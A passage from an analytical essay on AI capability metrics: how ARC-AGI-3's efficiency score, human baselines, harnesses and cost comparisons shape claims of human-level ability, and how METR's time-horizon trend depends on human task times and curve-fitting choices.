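From March to September, the best standard score rose by a factor of 125. Without squaring, the March score could have been from 0.5% to about 7%, by the loosest of the limits worked out earlier. The same reasoning puts GPT-6 Astra's linear score between about 63% and 79% (the square root of 62.7%). The linear score therefore rose by a factor of somewhere between 9 and 160, which is too wide a range to support any claim about a growth rate. But under both formulas the best model went from below 8% to above 60% in six months, so squaring didn't create the jump.

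The score mixes completion with efficiency, so it is harder to tell which one improved. For example, a second agent could always play at human efficiency but at first get stuck almost everywhere. Over four years, it completes levels carrying 1.6%, 6.3%, 25% and 100% of the total weight. The agent in the table completes every level and gets steadily more efficient. Leaving the cutoff aside, the two agents would have the same squared scores but different linear scores.

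The rise in 2026 probably came mostly from models completing more levels, since leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Plotting the share of levels completed and the typical efficiency ratio on those levels as separate lines would show this directly.

### How METR turns human times into a trend

METR measures time horizon in hours of human work, so the human data affect every point on the trend line. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The baseline therefore reflects only people who finished the task, as ARC-AGI-3's does.

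*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the current set of 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. Typically, about four people attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement of human time, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. Measurements are scarcest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) introduced this set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of 31 long ones.

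Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt is a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success $P$ on a task that takes humans a time $t$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The chance of success is exactly 50% at $t = h$, so $h$ is the time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR put $h$ at 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and the fitted slope means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.56. The curve gives GPT-5 an 80% chance on tasks of 26 minutes, 64% on tasks of about an hour, and 36% on tasks of about four and a half hours.

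A 50% chance of success on the curve mostly reflects differences between tasks. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. METR doesn't use release dates to fit the curves that it estimates horizons from, so the method doesn't force the line to be straight.

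### What moves the line and what tilts it

Suppose METR's human times were all wrong in a systematic way, so that every true time $t$ should be $c\,t^g$. The agents' passes and failures stay the same, and the logistic curve fits them exactly as well as before, with a slope of $\beta/g$. The new horizon is

$$h' = c\,h^g \quad\text{so that}\quad \log_2 h' = \log_2 c + g \log_2 h$$

The constant $c$ moves the whole line up or down. The exponent $g$ tilts it and divides the doubling time by $g$. Here are three models released six months apart:

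| Human times | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | 6 months |
| Doubled | 30 min | 60 min | 120 min | 6 months |
| Raised to the power 1.5 (in minutes) | 58 min | 164 min | 465 min | 4 months |

Most disputes about METR's human baselines concern a nearly constant factor. In a January 2026 note, METR said that different conventions could change time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Using the arithmetic mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. For times of one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the arithmetic mean is 2 hours 20 minutes. Treating a failed attempt of several hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that would also raise the averages. Testing top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would lower them.

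If a change like this affects all tasks equally, it has the same effect as shifting every release date by the same amount. With a doubling time of 131 days, METR's figure for models since 2023, a 25% change in human times is equivalent to a shift of about six weeks.

If the error grows with task length, the measured times are the true times raised to a power. METR points out that even such an error would have little effect on the doubling time, because its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. If METR had the shortest tasks right but overestimated the longest by a factor of two, with the error growing steadily in between, the power would be 1.075. A measured doubling time of 131 days would then correspond to a true one of 141.

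ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this on METR's data in November. Unlike METR's method, the reanalysis includes failed human attempts and the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

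Neither argument shows that a trend over a short period is reliable. Suppose the best horizon rises from 2 hours to 12 in six months, but METR has overestimated the length of the 12-hour tasks by a factor of two and has the 2-hour tasks right. The true rise is from 2 hours to 6, and the doubling time is 3.8 months instead of 2.3. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has raised this worry about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have only estimated times. ErnestScribbler describes a related bias that the available data can't rule out. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the human times would be too short for the long tasks only, and the true doubling time would differ from the measured one.

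### How much the latest points depend on the analysis

Time horizon estimates are least certain for the best models because few tasks are long enough to test them. In March 2026, METR published a second note on how much its results depend on the analysis. The note's main example was Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If a curve predicts a 99.9% success rate on one-minute tasks and the model succeeds on only 90%, the best fit becomes a much flatter curve, which crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. METR checked this by changing Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new record was strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

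METR also tried other curves. One version, which gives every model the same slope, predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than any other, including the standard one.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The times for the tasks that appear longest are therefore probably too high on average, which lengthens the horizons of the best models. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added artificial noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to a noise-free value. The extrapolation is rough, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect on Opus 4.6's horizon and sometimes raised it by 150%.

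| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 12 h |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The fall in the fourth row is mostly due to a handful of public tasks on improving machine-learning code, where Opus 4.6 did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

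On a trend line that doubles every 131 days, lowering the estimate from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes moves the model back by five months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which still contains all five values. The ends of that interval are more than three and a half doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

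Some mistakes can also change the slope of a trend line. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalised steep curves too heavily. According to METR, this tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, as an exponent slightly above 1 would. Correcting the error cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### The current doubling time

METR originally estimated a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Progress since 2023 has been faster, and the estimate for that period depends on the tasks. METR found a doubling time of 165 days with its old tasks and 131 days with the larger set it introduced in January 2026. The two estimates use mostly the same models, so changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth, about twice as much as any change to the human times did in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

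The figure of 131 days, a little over four months, is already hard to update because METR has warned since May 2026 that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a forecast from October, uses a range of four to seven months. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

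Forecasters can rely on the long-run trend more than on any single point. Time horizons grew from seconds to hours, which is not slow progress under any reasonable choice of human baseline. Whether the pace picked up again in 2026 is much less certain, because the answer depends on the longest tasks.

### A horizon based on human reliability

METR's human testers failed many tasks. A curve fitted to their results puts their success rate at 50% for tasks of about an hour and a half, which is shorter than GPT-5's horizon, and at about 22% for tasks of 16 hours. Extended to month-long tasks, the curve would give them about a 3% chance of success. It seems odd to require an AI to succeed half the time on such tasks before calling it human-level.

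A proposal from early 2026 therefore replaces the fixed 50% with the reliability of METR's own testers. The new horizon is the task length at which the AI's curve crosses the human one. If the log-odds of success are $\alpha - \beta \log_2 t$, with $t$ in minutes, the curves cross at

$$\log_2 t = \frac{\alpha_{\text{AI}} - \alpha_{\text{human}}}{\beta_{\text{AI}} - \beta_{\text{human}}}$$

For GPT-5, $\alpha$ is 4.1 and $\beta$ is 0.58, compared with 2.55 and 0.39 for the testers. With unrounded values, the two success curves cross at a task length of about four and a half hours. GPT-5 is more reliable than the testers on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones, because its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer.

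Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with about seven months for METR's version over the same period. Much of the difference comes from the denominator, which approaches zero as an AI's slope approaches the human slope. The horizon then goes to infinity, even if the AI improves at a constant pace.

This makes the result unstable, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5, whose slope of 0.40 was almost the same as the testers'. Under this proposal, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for the previous best model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The proposal's author warned against reading much into the Opus 4.5 figure.

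The horizon here depends heavily on the reference human. If better testers would have succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's horizon falls to 35.9 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's to 39.4, which reverses the order of the two models. Under METR's own definition, by contrast, how often humans fail has no direct effect on the horizon.

METR has played down its testers' success rates, saying that the testers had weak incentives to finish and often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If so, the curve for humans falls too steeply, and AI models overtook a weaker standard than "human reliability" suggests.

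The criticism behind the proposal is still valid. A 50% time horizon doesn't show whether an AI is as reliable as a person, and forecasters shouldn't use METR's trend line to predict when it will be. But comparing their reliability would take better human data, and probably a more stable measure, such as the difference between human and AI success rates at a few fixed task lengths.

### Are longer tasks harder?

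METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption using METR's results for 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve $f$, which may be steep in some places and flat in others but never goes down:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha_j - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

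Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI model $j$. The curve $f$ is the same for all models and converts human time into difficulty for an AI.

Their second, more detailed version also gives each task its own difficulty, which can lie above or below the curve, and allows for similarities between tasks in the same family. It also accounts for repeated attempts at the same task. If each attempt were an independent draw from METR's fitted curve, an AI would get the same result on every attempt in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%, so repeated attempts add less information than they seem to.

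The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where human time barely predicts how hard a task is for an AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's plot.

In terms of the earlier formula, the flat stretch acts like a very large exponent that applies only there. An AI whose ability rose at a constant rate would pass through that stretch quickly, so its time horizon would rise sharply without any unusual progress in ability.

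Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on families of tasks left out of the fitting. Both versions had better average scores than a straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. The improvement is concentrated in AI models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and is too small to distinguish from chance for most individual AI models. The curves almost coincide for the strongest AI models, so the flat stretch has little bearing on the latest horizons.

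Taking human time out of the vertical axis hardly changes the plot. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ directly, as in a Rasch model, after rescaling them to fit METR's horizons. The resulting line was almost identical to METR's ($R^2 = 0.996$). The abilities were even closer to METR's horizons than the study's own improved horizons were. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method may in effect be estimating ability, because each model's estimate uses its results on all the tasks and the flat stretch covers only some of them.

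This is reassuring about the shape of METR's line, but it doesn't confirm the doubling time. The abilities were rescaled with two constants chosen to match METR's results as closely as possible, and one of them sets the line's slope. Abilities alone show that AI models have advanced by roughly equal steps in equal times, but converting those steps into doublings of task length requires the human completion times.

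That conversion could change beyond the current data, which stop at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight part of the curve should continue for longer tasks. If difficulty levels off after a few days of human work, horizons could jump from days to months with little extra ability. If difficulty rises more steeply, the trend line will bend down even though AI progress hasn't slowed.

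### An index without a human

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates each model's capability from scores on many benchmarks, without using a reference human. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's underlying capability increases.

The choice of human testers can't bend this trend. The drawback, according to Nguyen and Fithian, is that the index is harder to interpret than a number of hours. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as on any interval scale, so it is meaningless to say that one model is twice as capable as another. Progress can still be twice as fast in one period as in another, because changing the unit changes both speeds by the same factor.

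METR used the index this way when it assessed Anthropic in November 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic had progressed about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as before. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) METR estimated that the rate of progress for capabilities in general had also about doubled, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

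Such a comparison depends on the S-shaped curves, though not on human data. If a point near the top of the index represents a smaller advance than a point near the bottom, some of the acceleration comes from the scale. A similar speed-up in time horizons would help support the finding, since human times and combined benchmarks have different weaknesses, but the shortage of long tasks currently makes this hard to check.

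### Does the gap between models close?

The formula also affects whether the gap between the best models and cheaper ones appears to widen. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier model, whose developer spends exponentially more on computing power, with a model on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, but the frontier model improves faster.

If a metric has an upper limit and never falls as computing power increases, the gap between the two models provably shrinks to zero eventually, because both scores rise towards the same ceiling. On a metric without a ceiling, the gap persists unless the metric grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power (given some conditions on how smoothly it grows).

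The same models can converge on one metric and diverge on another. Suppose a task consists of $n$ independent steps and a model fails each step with probability $\varepsilon$. Its chance of completing the task is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and the length at which this chance is 50% is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

In this example, the frontier model's error rate falls to a quarter in each period, and the cheaper model's falls by half:

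| Period | Error rates (frontier, cheaper) | Success on 10-step tasks | Gap | 50% horizon in steps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4%, 8% | 66%, 43% | 23 points | 17, 8 | 9 steps |
| 2 | 1%, 4% | 90%, 66% | 24 points | 69, 17 | 52 steps |
| 3 | 0.25%, 2% | 98%, 82% | 16 points | 277, 34 | 243 steps |
| 4 | 0.06%, 1% | 99%, 90% | 9 points | 1,109, 69 | 1,040 steps |

The success rates converge after the second period, while the gap in horizons keeps growing. The right metric depends on what people want from the models. The cheaper model will soon be good enough for a company that needs ten-step tasks done, but not for one that wants to hand over ever longer projects. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where the best programs can keep improving against one another even though any cheap smartphone already beats the world champion.

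When a score is capped, as ARC-AGI-3's is, the leading models' scores must move closer together as they approach 100%, even if the models' action counts keep diverging.

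## What a score near 0% or 100% says about human-level ability

In March 2026, ARC Prize announced that humans scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and that leading AI models scored below 1%. In November, a model scored 100%. To get from numbers like these to a claim about human-level ability, a reader has to accept an argument with several steps:

1. Intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills.
2. The number of actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game measures that efficiency.
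3. The reference human stands for human ability.
4. The agent and the people played under comparable conditions.
5. So a low score shows that the agent is below human level, and a score of 100% shows that it has closed the gap on these games.

### Intelligence as efficiency

The definition of intelligence comes from François Chollet, the AI researcher who co-founded ARC Prize. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that his 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed judging systems by how efficiently they acquire skills rather than by how well they perform a particular task. For example, a program that beats every professional at Go may be unable to learn any other game.

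This is a choice about what to call intelligence, so no experiment can refute it, but it limits what a low score means. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem. A defender of the benchmark can reply that models do best in fields, such as mathematics, where they have plenty of knowledge and exact feedback. Both points can be right, since a model can be far above human level at proving theorems while still being far below it at learning unfamiliar games.

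### Thinking is free

*ARC-AGI-3* uses the number of actions as a proxy for data, time, computing power and risk. It is a good proxy for data and risk, because a player who takes fewer actions has seen less of the game and has had fewer chances to do something disastrous. But an agent can take fewer actions by using more time and computing power, so the count is a poor measure of those. Banwait lists "zero-cost internal computation" among the properties of the score that shaped the design of his agent, which does a lot of calculation before each move.

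The human testers had the opposite incentive because they had 90 minutes for a whole session, a hard limit of 30 minutes per game and a bonus for each game they finished. In the game m0r0, the human baseline adds up to 1,107 actions, so anyone who finished in that many actions within the limit averaged about 1.6 seconds or less per action. At that speed, pressing a key to see what happens is a sensible strategy. The official limits that *VISTA* used gave AI models 12 hours per game.

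Part of GPT-6 Astra's lead in action efficiency may therefore come from people taking extra actions to save time. To measure how much, someone would have to pay testers for using few actions and give them unlimited time to think.

A ratio based on cost reverses the result. The run in which GPT-6 Astra used about half the reference human's actions per level cost $17,332, according to ARC Prize, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. Here is how that compares with what the testers earned:

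| | Human | GPT-6 Astra | Human cost divided by AI cost | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per game attempted, before bonuses | $12.78 | $315 | 4% | 0.2% |
| Per game finished, with bonuses | about $35 | about $315 | 11% | 1.3% |

The second row assumes that people finish 42% of games, as they did in the public set. If ARC Prize had kept its formula but counted dollars, the model that beat the human baseline would have scored around 1%.

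ARC Prize objects that most of a tester's fee pays for time and willingness to take part. It suggests the energy used by the brain as a closer comparison, and estimates that this costs 0.067 cents per game. But the model's bill also covers chips, buildings and the developer's profit, so a fair comparison would count only the energy used on each side. If OpenAI halved its prices, the cost ratio would double without the model playing any differently. Dollar costs usefully show whether a person or a model is cheaper to hire for these games, but they are a poor measure of intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots performance against cost.

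### First contact

The action count measures learning only if the player is new to the game. ARC Prize counts only a person's first run because it wants to measure "learning efficiency, not memorization". What counts as new is less certain for an AI model.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports giving Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle from an earlier benchmark in the series. The puzzle was a grid of numbers, and the prompt didn't name the benchmark or say which colours the numbers stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the benchmark's colour code. The foundation concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

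ARC-AGI-3's designers made its private games different from the public ones and from each other. To test for novelty, they checked whether a single program could solve two games in no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

These precautions make it hard to memorise the private games, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of home-made puzzle games. The model would start with skills that help in any such game, like a person who has played video games since childhood. Its score would correctly measure how fast it learns a new game now, but not how efficiently it acquired the skills it started with.

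### What the average tester scores

The reference human comes from a group of people who were willing to spend 90 minutes at a testing centre in San Francisco on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday for at least $115. The foundation didn't select them for special ability, but they aren't a random sample of humanity.

A more serious problem is that the reference is the median of those who completed a level, so the average tester scores below 100%. The rough forum estimate mentioned earlier was 40% to 80%, and OpenAI puts the average tester at 48% on the public games. OpenAI based its estimate on the official gameplay logs but doesn't show the calculation.

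The earlier upper limit of 67% covered only the five games with exactly ten plays. For the other 20, the replay table from ARC Prize shows how far the ten best players got. If everyone else got as far as is consistent with the table, and nobody lost points for inefficiency, the average score over all 25 games would be 64%.

For a lower limit, assume that the players outside the top ten completed nothing, except for five more people who are known to have finished lp85. The testers then completed 59% of the level weight on average. At least half of the people who complete a level match or beat the baseline, because the baseline is their median, and they earn full marks. So the average score must be at least half of 59%:

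$$29\% \le \text{average tester's RHAE} \le 64\%$$

This assumes that ARC Prize took its baselines from the same plays. OpenAI's 48% is near the middle of the range and looks believable. If it is right, the testers lost between a fifth and a quarter of the points available on their completed levels to slow play. The top of the 40% to 80% range is impossible for the public games, and the average for the private games is probably lower still because they are harder for people.

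### One model, three scores

People and models got the same short prompt, but that doesn't make the conditions equal. A model plays through a *harness*, the software that decides what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. Here is GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, with three harnesses:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with two extra settings | 38.3% |
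| Schema | 95.35% |

The first two results are from OpenAI. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, as it does in its own products. The score almost tripled, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

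The third harness, from Zeng and colleagues, makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use the program to plan. If the average tester scores 48%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the average person with two of these harnesses and far above with the third.

ARC Prize had good reasons to keep such software out of its official ranking. An untrained person can solve these games without advice on strategy, and the foundation wanted to know whether a model could too. But a harness may contain its designer's ideas about the games. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions an extreme case, a harness that gets 100% on the public set just by replaying human solutions.

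The foundation also had evidence that such help doesn't carry over from one game to another. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the games, then tested them on the rest of the public set. A harness from a team at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of tr87, but in bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it.

OpenAI's two settings differ because they contain no hints about the games. They only let the model retain its recent reasoning, as every human tester could. ARC Prize's main argument therefore doesn't apply to them. Its better argument is that models from different companies should face the same test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that its standard approach excludes provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

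By September, ARC Prize was publishing results for both setups. The foundation says the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. It still believes that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

The choice also changes which model is best. The adapted scores below are from the foundation's results and the standard ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a press report on the results of 4 December:

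| Model | Adapted | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

ARC Prize doesn't label the setup behind Claude's 97.7%, but its figure for Gemini is from the adapted harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapted harness and trails Claude by 11 points with the standard one. The standard column is reasonable for comparing companies' models, but the adapted column is fairer for comparing a model with people, because a person who forgot their reasoning after every key press would do badly too.

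Even the standard score of 70.3% is probably higher than the average tester's score. It exceeds the 64% limit for the public games, and people find the private games harder.

ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a harness where it could write and run its own code, and the model built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

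Performance also depends on how the game is presented. People see coloured shapes, while the standard interface sends models the grid as text. When Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 as a grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. It finished in 12 to 24 actions when given a picture, against about 10 for the human baseline. This was a single trial, so the exact numbers mean little, but the difference is large.

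*ARC-AGI-3* says that the text format isn't a limiting factor, because a model using the Duke software completed tr87 through the same interface. That proves a model can succeed with text if it has enough help, but the format might still hold back a model without help.

### Reading a score near zero

A score near zero depends on the harness as well as the model. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the official test at launch but reached 36.1% on the public games with a harness from the company Symbolica, according to Banwait's table of results. The public games are easier, which accounts for some of the difference. Still, the higher score shows that the model could learn at least some of these games, so it would have been wrong to conclude in March that it could not learn any.

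As with the launch scores, small differences near zero mean very little. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, a gap of about three tutorial levels across 55 games. ARC Prize also reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces to see where the models went wrong, which is a better use of such results than ranking the models.

Low scores at launch are also partly due to task selection, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A benchmark made of such tasks can show that they exist, but not how common they are among all the things people learn to do.

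### The median person, the best person or a panel

"Human level" can mean several things on ARC-AGI-3, and they correspond to very different scores:

| The agent matches | Its RHAE |
|---|---|
| The median tester's progress in each game | at most 62% on the public games |
| The median finisher on every level | 100% |
| The best tester on every level | 100% |
| A panel, by completing every level that anyone completed | anywhere from about 4% to 100% |

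The 62% is calculated from the replay table, with the same limit on game scores as before. In ft09, for example, the median tester completed two of six levels, which is worth at most 14%. The 4% is the score of an agent that completes every level but always uses five times as many actions as the baseline, the most that an official run allows.

ARC Prize's slogan that humans score 100% refers to the panel as a whole, as it did on ARC-AGI-2. The gap between a panel and its members was small on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people attempted its private tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task. On ARC-AGI-3, the average tester scores at least 36 points below the panel.

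An AI model would also score higher if it were evaluated as a panel. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of finishing any given game. If it played each game ten times, and evaluators counted the games it finished at least twice, it would score 95%. Zeng and colleagues' results already include a little of this effect, because when their first model scored below 80 on a game, they ran the game again with a second model, or with more reasoning, and kept the better score.

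ARC Prize has a strong case for the panel. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under that definition, a system falls short if there is even one skill that people can pick up and it can't. To show this, a benchmark needs only tasks that some people have learned without training, no matter how many others gave up. Requiring two independent solvers guards against flukes.

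The evidence in March easily met that standard. The foundation had 135 games that untrained people had finished, and the leading models could complete very little of them in the official setup, whether or not the formula squared their efficiency. Critics who point to the average human score of 48% are right about the slogan, but that score doesn't weaken the claim behind it.

The drawback of this defence is that no individual needs to reach the standard. The definition describes what humanity can do collectively, but most readers will picture one human when ARC Prize writes that "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human". The average tester would fail to meet the standard on the public games alone.

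The definition also makes failure more informative than success. A model that can't learn a game people can learn falls short of human-level ability, but solving any number of games wouldn't prove that it could acquire every human skill.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that the model was AGI. It pointed out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. Marcus (2026), one of the field's best-known sceptics, took the same view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks.

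### The ceiling at 100%

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that it has almost no room left to improve. By 20 November, ARC Prize had listed six results between 96.37% and 100%. The benchmark has 55 games, each worth 1.8 points, so the gap between the highest and lowest of these results is equivalent to about two games.

The ceiling also hides the effect of changes to a single model. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted harness, where the maximum setting scored slightly lower than the one two steps below it. More reasoning might still have saved many actions, but scores this close to 100% could barely rise to reflect that.

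We also can't tell from a score of 100% whether an agent has overtaken the best people. On average, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions than the median finisher. In the earlier example of a level that five people finished in 20, 24, 40, 60 and 100 actions, the model would finish in about 19, just ahead of the best player. On a level where the best player needed only a third as many actions as the median finisher, the same percentage reduction would leave the model well behind the best player.

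The foundation could make a stricter comparison using its data on the best first runs and its estimates of expert play. An agent that beats the best first run on most levels would be better than any of the testers. An agent that gets close to the expert minimum would raise the suspicion that it had seen the game before, since even a brilliant newcomer usually has to explore.

According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If models again start near 0%, that will be evidence of a gap between models and humans in invention, but models will still have closed the gap in learning unfamiliar games.
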